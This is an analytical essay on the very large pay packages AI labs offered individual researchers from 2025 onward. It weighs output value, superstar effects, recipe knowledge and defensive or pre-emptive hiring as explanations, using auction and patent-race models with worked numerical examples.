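# Defensive hiring of AI researchers and what extreme pay offers show about labs' beliefs

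## The offers, and how much of them expected output can explain

Since the summer of 2025, a few AI companies have offered individual researchers pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the offers that became public came from Meta, which was hiring people from OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic for a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Here, an *extreme offer* means a package of tens of millions of dollars or more for one researcher, whether or not the researcher accepts it.

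Offers this large can look like evidence that a company has *short timelines*, meaning that it expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, within a few years. They can also look like evidence that it expects *winner-take-all returns*, meaning that the first or best firm in a market will get nearly all the profit. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* explains the offers in roughly this way, saying that AI's leaders see a race to superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at every task), think the winner will dominate the world, and so "just keep adding more zeros."

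They may think so, but some arithmetic shows how a researcher could also be worth $100 million to a company that sells advertising and has no view on AGI.

### The sums, and the quarrel over them

The first big number came from a competitor's chief executive, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who complained on a podcast in June 2025 about Meta's "giant offers" to his staff (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Newspapers then reported sums for named researchers. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* repeats the New York Times's reporting on Matt Deitke, who was 24. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* covers Ruoming Pang, formerly the head of AI models at Apple, and TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* covers a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* collects what Wired and Bloomberg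 reported about Meta's other recruits. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) repeats a rumour from China about Guo Daya, a main author of the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, who left for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

| Researcher | Reported sum | Period | Source | Outcome | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed OpenAI staff | $100 million signing bonuses, and more than that in yearly pay | Bonus on signing, then yearly | Altman, in Fortune | Not public | Meta: total pay, for a few leadership roles |
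| Matt Deitke | $125 million, then up to $250 million | Four years (second offer) | New York Times, via IBTimes UK | Refused the first, accepted the second | No specific denial reported |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million | Several years, with milestones | Bloomberg and others, via Outlook Business | Accepted; left for OpenAI in early 2026 | No specific denial reported |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | Six years | Wall Street Journal, via TNW | Refused; joined months later for an undisclosed sum | Meta: "inaccurate and ridiculous" |
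| Unnamed Meta recruits | Up to $300 million | Four years | Wired, via *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* | Hired | Meta called such reports false |
| Guo Daya | Nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | Not stated | Rumour, via 万 | Joined ByteDance | Unconfirmed |

Within days, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, responded by telling a staff meeting that Altman was "being dishonest", according to Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. In the fuller wording that Siegler reproduces, he called the claim "just a lie". But he then conceded a good deal of it, saying that Meta did have a small number of leadership roles that "command a premium" and that the $100 million was a total made up of several things, not a sign-on bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta, also rejected the story of the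 $100 million signing bonus, according to Gerut (2025), in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*. Wired, again as relayed by *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, reported that $100 million was the first year's total in some larger multi-year deals.

So the dispute is mostly about whether the figure meant cash on signing or the total package, and how many people got such an offer. Hardly anyone denies that packages around $100 million existed. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value at stake, according to 宁 (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Neither Altman nor Meta, the two main sources, was neutral. Altman was trying to keep his staff, and Meta had thousands of employees who might wonder why they hadn't received similar offers. The New York Times, cited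 by Axios, put Meta's typical offer to an elite researcher in the tens of millions.

The $1.5 billion figure deserves the most suspicion. It was the maximum value of an offer Tulloch turned down, and nobody has disclosed what he later accepted. When he left Meta in September 2026, reportedly for Anthropic, the refused offer was reported as if he had accepted it. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions an unnamed researcher, apparently Tulloch, whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

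Headline figures also often include company stock that is paid out over several years and depends on conditions such as performance targets, continued employment and the share price. Pang stayed at Meta for barely seven months (Business Today, 2026), which would be about 15 percent of a four-year deal. Meta's offers also included compensation for equity that recruits forfeited by leaving their old employer, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of the 2025 hiring season. That compensation could be a big part of the total for a researcher with a large unvested stake in a fast-growing start-up, and it has nothing to do with what the new employer expects from the future.

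Ordinary pay in the field is high, but far below these offers. Fortune gave a range of $305,000 to $581,000 a year for research scientists at Meta in 2025. Kabir found in Anthropic's prospectus that by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year, averaged across its whole staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made $18 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). Deitke would average more than three times Amodei's pay per year if he collected his whole package.

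Pay in China is lower but similarly distributed. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi chatbot) now get 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year or more, and recruiters consider anything below 20 million yuan uncompetitive for a senior DeepSeek researcher. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes a pyramid with a few people per company at the top making over 100 million yuan a year. Below them, each large company has ten or twenty people making over 10 million. Rank-and-file algorithm researchers get 2 to 3 million, and doctoral interns in core areas get as much as 6,000 yuan a day.

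### What one person's work could be worth

*Output value* is what an employer expects to gain from a person's own work, including the knowledge they bring. An employer with no other motive for hiring has no reason to offer more than this, and may pay far less if nobody else is bidding.

Meta made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024. Avi Goldfarb, who studies AI at the University of Toronto's business school, told the Washington Post that if the right person in the right place raised that by 10 percent, $100 million would be too little to pay them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article as *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*.

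Ten percent is a lot to credit to one employee, but the improvement needed to cover the cost is much smaller. Paying someone $100 million in a single year would take a gain equal to 0.16 percent of Meta's 2024 profit. Deitke's package, at $62.5 million a year, would take 0.1 percent, and even the disputed Tulloch offer, at $250 million a year for six years, would take only 0.4 percent each year. None of these gains requires AGI. A better model would only have to make the feed slightly more engaging, target advertising slightly better, or stop a competitor's product from drawing people away.

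That last possibility matters especially to Meta. Andrew Ng, who led the Google Brain research team when it started in 2011, points out in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* that Meta's business depends on people viewing material made by other users. If people view AI-generated material instead, Meta must supply it or lose advertising revenue to companies that do. An executive could hold this view without expecting AGI within the next fifty years.

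The revenue base has grown very fast for companies that sell AI directly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. One percent of that quarter's sales is $170 million. This overstates what one percent would be worth to the company's owners, because sales are not profit and the company made an operating loss that quarter. Still, a nine-figure package looks less extreme next to current revenue than it did in mid-2025, and that revenue comes from products that already exist.

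Goldfarb cautioned that nobody knows how transformative AI will be, so it is "not obvious that they're being over- or underpaid." Goldfarb also said the usual comparison with sport is misleading in one respect, because only one team wins the championship while a business market can have many winners, and it is unclear whether AI is a winner-take-all market.

### Small differences, large pay

An employer can use a percentage of profit to work out what an improvement is worth, but this doesn't explain why one person should get so much of that money when somebody nearly as good would work for a fiftieth of the pay. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, addresses this question by applying the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. The effect requires two conditions.

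One condition is that a single person's work must be able to serve a very large market. An actor's performance can reach any number of viewers at once, while a plumber fixes one sink at a time. In American wage data, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation; among truck drivers the ratio is 1.4. The other condition is that quantity must be a poor substitute for quality, just as two slower sprinters can't replace one fast one. Otherwise, employers would hire more people at lower pay, and nobody would get a superstar's wage.

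Epoch AI thinks that AI research meets both. ChatGPT has close to a billion users on a handful of underlying models, so an improvement to one model reaches all of its users. Substitution is difficult because scarce computing power limits how many large experiments a frontier lab can run. Suppose it can run ten at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more of the merely very good researchers does not help much, because they get the same two insights and miss the third that the superstar would find.

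Suppose, using invented prices, that the third insight is worth $100 million across the whole user base and a very good researcher costs $2 million. The lab would then pay up to $102 million for the superstar, who is one and a half times as productive as the very good researcher but would earn up to 51 times as much. This is why Epoch AI warns against assuming that a hundredfold pay gap reflects a hundredfold gap in ability.

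The example depends heavily on the assumption that the very good researchers all find the *same* two insights. Suppose instead that each has an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from each experiment. One researcher still averages two insights from ten experiments, but two together average 3.6, because the chance that both miss a given experiment is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Those two would cost $4 million and outperform the superstar. The premium therefore depends on how far good researchers' judgment overlaps, which nobody seems to have measured. Epoch AI concedes that there is no good way to quantify researcher quality, and that labs may misjudge how much it matters. A ByteDance employee told reporters from 华尔街见闻 that the company keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that if a competitor takes one whole team the other can fill the gap. This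 suggests that good researchers can substitute for one another.

The value of another superstar also depends on how many a lab already has. In a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, which Epoch AI discusses, researchers search independently through a stock of ideas, and each unit of effort finds new ones at a rate proportional to how many remain. If there are *N* ideas to find and *k* is the search rate, then effort *E* finds *N*(1 − e^(−*kE*)) of them, and the value of one more researcher falls exponentially. If each person finds a fifth of the remaining ideas, the first hire finds 20 percent of the stock, the fifth about 8 percent, and the sixteenth 0.7 percent. Meta hired at least sixteen scientists and engineers in its first wave. Real researchers coordinate and have different strengths, so the true decline is surely gentler. But if Meta was buying output, the model suggests it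 would offer a few enormous packages and many smaller ones, which is more or less what Bosworth and the New York Times described.

Besides the superstar effect, Epoch AI's essay points to a race among labs to automate much of human labour. It puts the prize at potentially tens of trillions of dollars a year, so even a slightly better chance of winning could be worth a great deal, and it links Meta's alleged $100 million packages to this race. This explanation depends on something close to a belief in AGI. The superstar effect does not, because the market for existing products is large enough to produce it.

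### Salaries beside the computing bill

Ng estimated that a typical software start-up spends 70 to 80 percent of its money on salaries. Companies that train large models spend most of theirs on hardware. Meta planned capital spending of $66 to $72 billion in 2025, a good part of it for AI, and Ng thought it reasonable to add a few billion in salaries "to make sure this hardware is used well." Years earlier, while running a team that scaled up AI, Ng had built spreadsheets to find the best number of employees and graphics processors for a fixed budget, given an estimate of the output they would produce together.

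This reasoning works because researchers and chips are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. If a researcher raises the useful yield of a computing budget *C* by a fraction *g*, the gain is *g* × *C*, so the same researcher is worth more to a lab with a larger budget. If a third of the $66 billion at the low end of Meta's plan went to AI, a researcher paid $62.5 million a year would have to improve the yield by about 0.3 percent to cover that pay. Avoiding a failure counts as much as making an improvement. According to 华尔街见闻, a full training experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or even more than 100 million, so one mistake can cost more than several researchers' salaries.

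Budgets have grown since. Epoch AI, in a separate spending breakdown, put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That left less than a third for staff and everything else. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's operating expenses were $17.5 billion, of which $1.7 billion, just under a tenth, went on employees. It spent $5.0 billion in the same quarter on computing power rented at short notice, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A researcher who cut the need for that computing power by 2 percent would have saved $100 million in the quarter. Anthropic has also signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the four largest cloud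 companies plan to spend a total of more than $700 billion in 2026, according to 宁.

Salaries are a small share of the total, but this shows only that a company can afford an extreme offer, not that the researcher is worth it. The justification for the offer is the claim that this particular person raises *g*, and the evidence for that is mostly the judgment of the people making the offers.

The companies may be buying all this hardware because they expect AGI. The salaries would then follow from that belief, but only through the hardware spending, which is already public. A $70 billion capital budget is nearly 300 times the size of a $250 million pay package, so someone who has taken account of the budget learns little more about the company's beliefs from a package meant to make that budget go further.

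### Knowledge that walks in with the recruit

A researcher hired from another frontier lab provides part of their output value on the first day, because they know which experiments that lab ran and how they turned out, including the failures, which nobody publishes. Epoch AI counts these trade secrets among the reasons for high pay, since the new employer would have to spend heavily to repeat the work. Ng similarly says that a key hire may also give Meta "insight into a competitor's technology."

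Researchers in China call this knowledge the recipe. It covers how large to make the model, in what proportions to mix the data, what course training should take, and which tricks matter. 华尔街见闻 compares it to the early semiconductor industry, where much of the manufacturing know-how could not be patented and so spread when engineers changed jobs. One headhunter estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining effort (the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data). The report's strongest example is Zhou Chang, who had run pretraining at Alibaba for multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. ByteDance hired Zhou in 2024 at a salary on the order of 10 million yuan, and the report credits Zhou with a quick breakthrough that became the basis of ByteDance's successful video model, Seedance. This is a single success described in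 hindsight, and nobody tracks the expensive recruits whose recipes did not transfer.

Unlike research talent, a recipe goes stale, and an employer needs it only once. The second recruit from the same team brings much less that is new, and last year's settings may be useless for next year's model. An employer buying a recipe should be willing to pay early and not mind much if the person leaves. Storyboard18 reported that Deitke's deal put as much as $100 million of the $250 million in the first year. That fits the purchase of a recipe, but a front-loaded deal is also a good way to win over somebody who has already said no.

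Recruits may bring people as well as knowledge. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Amy Anton, a recruiter at Lightspeed Venture Partners, compared a big name to a star quarterback who draws other players to the team. Counting this draw as part of a recruit's own work stretches the idea, but the gain still comes from what the employer can go on to build.

Expected output can therefore explain a large part of these sums. It alone seems enough to explain packages in the tens of millions, given the profits and computing budgets involved. It could plausibly explain about $200 million at a company of Meta's size, but much less plausibly at a smaller one. Even Apple, which had plenty of money, declined to counter Meta's offer to Pang, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The percentages could in theory justify $1.5 billion, but one person would have to produce $250 million in value a year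 for six years, and star recruits in this field have been leaving within a year.

### From pay to belief

The argument for inferring beliefs from pay is that a company would make an extreme offer only if it expected an enormous return from the person's work, and that only AGI within a few years, or a market that goes almost entirely to one company, could produce a return that large. On this argument, a company that makes such an offer must expect one or both.

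An employer may also have *strategic motives*, which could raise an offer regardless of what the person's own work is worth. The company may gain *investor value* if hiring or keeping a celebrated researcher raises investors' opinion of it. It may gain *disruption value* if its offers cause disorder and extra cost inside a rival, as when OpenAI reworked its pay after losing staff to Meta. *Denial value* is the loss the employer avoids by keeping the person from working for competitors. 宁 thinks this last motive sets the price at the very top, where buyers bid according to how much they would lose if a rival got the person.

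## Paying to keep one person from a rival

Suppose two AI labs want the same researcher. Each would gain from her work (her output value), and each would lose customers if she went to the other and improved its products. The value of avoiding that loss is her denial value. A lab that expects its rival to hire her if it doesn't should be willing to bid up to the sum of the two.

### Two labs and one researcher

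Lab A would gain $30 million from a researcher's work and lose $60 million if she worked for Lab B. Lab B would gain $50 million from her work and lose $20 million if she worked for Lab A. These amounts are relative to the case in which she works for neither lab.

| She works for | A's profit, before her pay | B's profit, before her pay | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | +30 | −20 | +10 |
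| B | −60 | +50 | −10 |

A will bid up to 90, because at that price it ends up 60 worse off (30 − 90), the same as if B had hired her. By the same reasoning, B will bid up to 70. If they bid openly against each other, B drops out at 70 and A hires her for about that much, more than twice what her work is worth to A.

A pays about 70 because that is the most B would pay (50 + 20). A's fear of losing 60 decides who wins but doesn't affect the price, so A would still pay about 70 if it stood to lose 600. An outsider who sees a huge package can therefore infer roughly what the losing bidder would have paid, but can infer about the winner only that output value and denial value together come to at least that sum.

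She also ends up at the lab that gains less from her work. Without denial value, B would have hired her for about 30. With it, A wins because 30 + 60 is more than 50 + 20. Equivalently, 30 − 20 is more than 50 − 60, and these differences are the totals in the table's last column. She goes wherever the two labs' joint profits, before her pay, are larger.

A gains 30 and pays 70, so it is 40 worse off than if neither lab had hired her. B is 20 worse off, so both labs would have preferred her to become a professor.

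Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out the general form of this auction. In their opening example, the United States and Russia had no use for the ageing Soviet missiles in Ukraine but paid a great deal to keep them from spreading. American aid in 1994 included $350 million towards dismantling them. The economists also apply the idea to superstars, arguing that their price will reflect the profits an employer would lose if a competitor hired them. A star researcher can therefore earn a premium for being kept from a rival as well as one for output.

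They also show that a seller can sometimes get more than the runner-up's price. If the researcher can credibly threaten to join B unless A pays in full, she can get up to 90 from A. If hiring her would hurt the other lab more than it would help the lab that hired her, whichever lab that was, she earns the most by working for neither and having both pay her for it. In the example, this would happen if A gained only 10 from her work. A would then pay 60 and B would pay 20. Ukraine did something like this, but it is hard to imagine a researcher selling two labs the same promise to stay idle.

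A's limit of 90 assumes that B will certainly hire her if A doesn't. If there is only an even chance of that, A should stop at 30 + 30 = 60. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) points out that a bidder's willingness to pay in such a market depends on what the other bidders will do.

### Patents that nobody uses

Economists first studied this reasoning closely in the case of patents. *Pre-emption* means buying something scarce before a rival can, because the buyer would be worse off if the rival had it. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist may pre-emptively patent substitutes for its own product. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) presents their argument as an auction in which a monopolist and a potential entrant bid for a patent that would let the entrant into the market.

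In a standard model of competition, each of *m* identical firms sharing a market earns (*g*/(*m* + 1))², where *g* is the gap between the most any customer would pay for a unit and the cost of making it. If *g* is 12, a monopolist earns 36, and two competitors earn 16 each. The entrant will bid up to 16 for the patent. The monopolist will bid up to 20, because entry would cut its profit from 36 to 16, so it wins and pays 16. An unused, or "sleeping", patent keeps the entrant out just as well as one the monopolist uses, so the patent's output value can be zero.

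The monopolist outbids the entrant because competition would reduce total profits, from 36 to 32 in this example. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale*, show that the entrant can outbid the monopolist if the two products are different enough to appeal to separate demand and one firm would make both less efficiently than two firms would. By the same logic, denial value is high for an AI lab if a rival's better model would take its customers, and low if the model would mostly attract new ones. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and that growth is unlikely to have come entirely from other labs' sales.

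Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that patents cannot be transferred afterwards. If they can, the firm that is best at research wins the patent and then makes a deal, and an inefficient monopolist has no reason to get there first. This objection is much weaker for employees than for patents, because an employer can't resell an employee.

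### Buying before the rival has looked

That difference between people and patents is central to the model of *acquihires* in *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025). In an acquihire, a company buys a start-up to get its staff. The paper examines when this leads to *talent hoarding*, which means employing people who would be more productive elsewhere so that others cannot have them.

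Two identical firms compete in one market. A start-up operates in an unrelated market, so buying it would not remove a competitor. A firm that buys it shuts it down and puts the team to work on its own products. For each firm, the team is a high match with probability λ and a low match otherwise, and each firm knows only its own match. With a high match, the buyer's profit rises by more than the start-up was earning. With a low match, it rises by less, so the purchase loses money before counting any benefit from keeping the team from the other firm. The other firm's profit falls most if the buyer is a high match.

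Firm 1 finds the start-up first and can make an offer. If they don't reach a deal, firm 2 can bid, and then the game ends.

The way to solve such a game is to start from the end. Firm 2 has nobody left to pre-empt, so it buys only if it is a high match. Firm 1 also buys if it is a high match. If it is a low match, it has to weigh a certain loss on the purchase against the risk that firm 2 turns out to be a high match. Let *F* be its profit if nobody buys, *e* the start-up's earnings (which are also the price), *L* its profit with a low-match team before paying for it, and *R* its profit if a high-match rival gets the team. Then it buys if

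λ ≥ (*e* + *F* − *L*) / (*F* − *R*).

The numerator is firm 1's loss on the purchase, and the denominator is its loss if a high-match rival gets the team. For example, let *F* be 100, *e* 20, *L* 110 and *R* 60. Firm 1 pays 20 for a team that adds only 10 to its profit, so it loses 10. If a high-match rival got the team, firm 1 would lose 40. It should therefore buy if there is at least a one-in-four chance that the rival is a high match. It can't wait to find out whether the rival is one, because the team may be gone by then.

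In this model, the hoarder pays only what the start-up was already earning, because no other bidder has appeared yet.

### When hoarding pays

Benkert and colleagues then change the assumptions one at a time. The order of bidding matters a great deal. Suppose both firms know about the team and bid at once. Using the same numbers, suppose one firm is a high match that would earn 160 with the team but only 90 if its low-match rival bought it. The high-match firm will bid up to 160 − 90 = 70, and the low-match firm will bid up to 110 − 60 = 50. The high-match firm wins, so the team goes to the firm that can use it better, but the price is now about 50 instead of 20. Of the losing firm's bid of 50, only 10 reflected what it would have gained from the team's work, and the other 40 was the value of keeping the team from its rival.

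So the desire to keep someone from a rival can make that person very expensive without any hoarding. A firm that is a poor match for a team would win an open auction only if the firms' joint profits were higher with the team working there. Benkert and colleagues think this is unlikely if the firms sell interchangeable products, but possible if each has many loyal customers.

The team's bargaining power also makes hoarding less profitable. If the team can get half the surplus from a deal, firm 1 has to compensate it for giving up the chance of a better offer from firm 2. With the numbers above, firm 1 would then buy only if the chance of a high-match rival were at least 50 percent, instead of 25 percent. If the team can get more than three quarters of the surplus, hoarding is never profitable.

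Firms are most likely to hoard talent when they have few competitors, especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger, because the dominant firm has more profit at risk. A monopolist that faces only a possible entrant has less reason to hoard, because the entrant may never come. Hoarding disappears when there are very many competitors, because each firm has little profit to protect.

Going from two firms to three can raise the expected loss from a rival's purchase, however. In the paper's numerical example, a low-match team is useless to its buyer, so the only reason to buy it is to keep it from rivals. When a high-match rival buys the team, each other firm loses 2.67 if there are two firms and 1.5 if there are three. But the chance that at least one rival is a high match rises from 20 to 36 percent, so the expected loss rises slightly, from 0.533 to 0.54. (The paper prints the chance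 of a high match as 0.1, but its results only come out with 0.2.) Extending the calculation gives an expected loss of about 0.47 for four firms and 0.17 for ten.

### How far AI labs fit the model

The number of competitors is about right for defensive hiring. The publicly reported offers to well-known researchers in the United States involve Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple, Anthropic and a few start-ups. That is more than two or three, but few enough for each to care what a particular rival does. China has a similar group.

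It is less clear which firm would be the dominant one. OpenAI has the most popular chatbot and so has many users to lose, but Meta made most of the extreme offers. Meta could plausibly count as dominant in a different market, social media advertising, where rivals' AI also threatens it. However, counting other markets makes the prediction rather easy to satisfy.

Sequential bidding doesn't fit the extreme offers well. Benkert and colleagues expect it when people are not yet widely known, and suggest a simultaneous auction when they are already established. Most of the researchers who got extreme offers had an employer who could counter, and other labs that would gladly have talked to them. Deitke refused Meta's first offer and got one twice as large, which suggests he had bargaining power. In the model, hoarding is easiest when a company spots somebody early and pays little. If AI labs do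 hoard, they are more likely to do it with doctoral students, interns and small start-ups than with people on nine-figure packages.

An extreme offer looks much more like the open auction between A and B. Its price may well include the value of keeping the person from a rival, but the offer isn't evidence that the company has no useful work for them.

People in the technology industry have described the motive. Benkert and colleagues quote the commentator John Gruber, who blamed the layoffs of early 2023 mainly on large companies having hired people, needed or not, to keep them from competitors and start-ups. They also cite a similar view from Sam Lessin, whose file-sharing start-up Drop.io Facebook bought and shut down in 2010. Both men know the industry, but they were describing the hiring of ordinary engineers during a boom. The economists acknowledge that cheap credit and a surge in demand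 also explain much of that hiring.

### If the rival can hire someone else

Hiring the researcher denies B nothing if B can hire someone equally good. If B could find a near substitute three times in four, hiring her would protect A only in the remaining quarter of cases. Her denial value to A would fall from 60 to 15, and A would now bid at most 45.

B's limit should fall too, since B has less reason to pay for someone it can replace. If she is equally replaceable for both labs, each number in the example falls to a quarter of its original value. A's limit becomes 22.5 and B's 17.5, and A hires her for about 17.5 instead of 70.

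A could try to hire the substitutes as well, but this gets expensive quickly. Vickers analyses the case in which any one of several patents would let an entrant in, so the monopolist must win them all. In the patent example, keeping the entrant out is worth 20 to the monopolist and each patent costs 16, so pre-emption makes sense if there is one patent but not if there are two, which would cost 32. In Gilbert and Newbery's own treatment, new patents keep appearing, so, as Vickers points out, the monopolist has to keep pre-empting.

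Even the 200 or so people thought able to lead a large pretraining effort in China are too many for one company to hire, and new researchers keep entering the field. Hiring someone to keep them from a rival makes more sense when that person has unusual knowledge, such as the details of an unpublished training method that only a few people have used. It also makes more sense for a short period, while the rival looks for a replacement.

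The superstar explanation of high pay has the same weakness, since it too works only if other good researchers can't do what the star does. The value of keeping someone from a rival can add to an irreplaceable researcher's pay, but it can't explain very high pay for anyone else.

### If other labs benefit too

Suppose a third lab, C, would also lose 60 if B had the researcher. If A hires her, C avoids that loss without paying for it, so A and C would each like the other to do the bidding. Das Varma and De Stefano (2022) describe this as a general problem with keeping competitors out of a market: when there is more than one established firm, deterrence is a public good among them, and each has an incentive to free-ride on the others.

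In the patent model, with *g* still at 12, two established firms earn 16 each, and a third competitor would reduce each firm's profit to 9. The newcomer will bid up to 9 for a patent that lets it in. Each established firm would lose only 7, so neither will bid more than 7 alone, even though their combined loss of 14 would justify outbidding the newcomer. They could pool their money, as Vickers discusses, but two labs that jointly paid to keep a researcher away from a third could expect scrutiny from antitrust authorities.

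The lab with the most at stake may be less likely to make a defensive offer. In the equilibria that Ju and Yoo (2021) studied in *Entry Deterrence and Free Riding in License Auctions*, established firms decide partly at random whether to make a pre-emptive bid. The firm that entry would hurt more has a stronger incentive to free-ride and is less likely to bid. But the model in Gilbert and Vives (1986), *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, shows no underinvestment in keeping entrants out. The established firms may even keep an entrant out when all of them would have made more money by letting it in. So theory alone doesn't settle how much free-riding to expect.

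Hiring may also be less prone to free-riding than these models suggest. A lab that hires a researcher gets her work as well as the denial, so some of what it pays for is a benefit that other labs don't share. Her move to A also makes A a stronger competitor to C, so C gains only to the extent that she would have been more dangerous to it at B. Free-riding should therefore matter most when a lab has little use for the researcher's work, which is the case that a denial explanation most depends on.

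### If the person leaves

A company that buys a patent can keep it until it expires, but an employee can resign. A lab can't sell its researchers to a rival, and they can leave for one without the rival paying the lab, except where a contract and local law prevent it.

Suppose the 60 A would lose to B is spread evenly over four years, or 1.25 a month. If the researcher leaves for B after seven months, about as long as Pang stayed at Meta, A has avoided a loss of only 8.75. Early departures happen outside AI too. Benkert and colleagues cite research finding that employees who join through an acquisition leave at a higher rate than regular hires, possibly because they prefer working at start-ups.

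Stock that vests over several years limits an employer's loss when a researcher leaves early, because the employer keeps the unvested part. In effect, the employer pays to keep the researcher from a rival only for as long as the researcher stays. A company that cared mainly about keeping someone from a rival would therefore want most of the pay to come late. Deitke's front-loaded package suited that purpose poorly, unless Meta thought that a rival would have done most of the damage in the first year. That isn't absurd, given how quickly training recipes go out of date.

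A company can sometimes have more control over a start-up's founders than over its own employees. In another version of the model by Benkert and colleagues, a firm buys a stake in the start-up that may let it block a sale to a competitor. If that blocking power is strong enough, buying a stake can be a cheaper way to keep the team from a rival than buying the whole company. But the stake only helps block a sale of the company, so the rival can still hire the founders away one at a time.

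If a recruit later leaves for a rival, the employer may be worse off than if it had never hired them, because the rival gets both the person and whatever they learned about how the first lab trains its models.

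## Paying to make researchers dearer for every competitor

A company can also hold competitors back if its hiring pushes up pay across the field. Every rival then has to spend more to do the same research, and some firms considering entering the market may decide not to. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. Unlike pre-emption, it can work even if the people the company hires would never have joined a rival.

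But the company has to pay the higher wage too, so economists usually expect a large employer to hold wages down instead. It can do this by hiring fewer people if it has *monopsony power*, meaning that it accounts for enough of the demand for a kind of worker to affect the wage. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) worked out when such an employer would do better to push wages up. They call this *defensive hiring*, a term that can also cover paying to keep a particular person from a rival.

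### How a higher wage keeps firms out

In their model, an established firm (the incumbent) earns a steady profit, and many potential entrants would like to replace it. Each entrant needs one researcher and has its own probability of inventing a better product. If one succeeds, it takes the whole market and the incumbent's profit falls to zero, which is the "creative destruction" of the title.

The incumbent first chooses a wage and hires researchers. The entrants then hire from the remaining researchers at the same wage, because they don't need to offer more and nobody would accept less.

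A company enters the market only if its chance of success, multiplied by what success is worth after the costs of entry, at least covers the researcher's wage. Suppose success is worth $20 million after those costs. At a wage of $1 million, an entrant needs at least a 5 percent chance of success, and doubling the wage raises that minimum to 10 percent. Potential entrants with chances between 5 and 10 percent then stay out, so the incumbent is less likely to face a new competitor.

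An incumbent that raises pay defensively must also hire more researchers. A higher wage attracts more people to the field while entrants want to hire fewer, so the incumbent has to employ the difference itself.

### The wage equation

The incumbent's best wage is the researcher's marginal product, minus a markdown for monopsony power, plus a markup for defence:

*w* = *m* − *n*/*s* + *D*/*s*

Here *m* is a researcher's output value, the amount that one more researcher's own work adds to the incumbent's expected profit. The incumbent employs *n* researchers and adds *s* more for each extra dollar of wage. Each extra dollar also lowers the chance that an entrant displaces the incumbent. *D* is the expected loss avoided as a result, which equals the incumbent's profit multiplied by the fall in that chance.

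The equation comes from weighing the effects of raising the wage by one dollar. The incumbent pays *n* dollars more to its existing staff and avoids *D* dollars of expected losses. It also hires *s* more researchers, each of whom produces *m* and costs *w*. It should keep raising the wage until the gains and costs of another dollar are equal, which happens when *s*(*m* − *w*) − *n* + *D* = 0. Solving for *w* gives the equation.

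For example, suppose a researcher's marginal product is $2 million, and the incumbent has 100 researchers and hires another 100 for each extra $1 million of wage. Its profit is $15 billion, and each extra $1 million of wage cuts the chance of displacement by one percentage point. That avoids an expected loss of $150 million, so *D* is 150. In millions of dollars, the wage is 2 − 100/100 + 150/100 = 2.5. The incumbent pays each researcher $500,000 more than her work brings in, so it loses $50 million a year on its research team. It accepts this loss because the high wage keeps entrants away.

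If the same wage rise cut the chance of displacement by only a third of a percentage point, *D* would be 50 and the wage would be 2 − 1 + 0.5 = $1.5 million. The defensive term would still add $500,000 to pay, but researchers would earn less than they produce, because pay exceeds output value only when *D* is greater than *n*.

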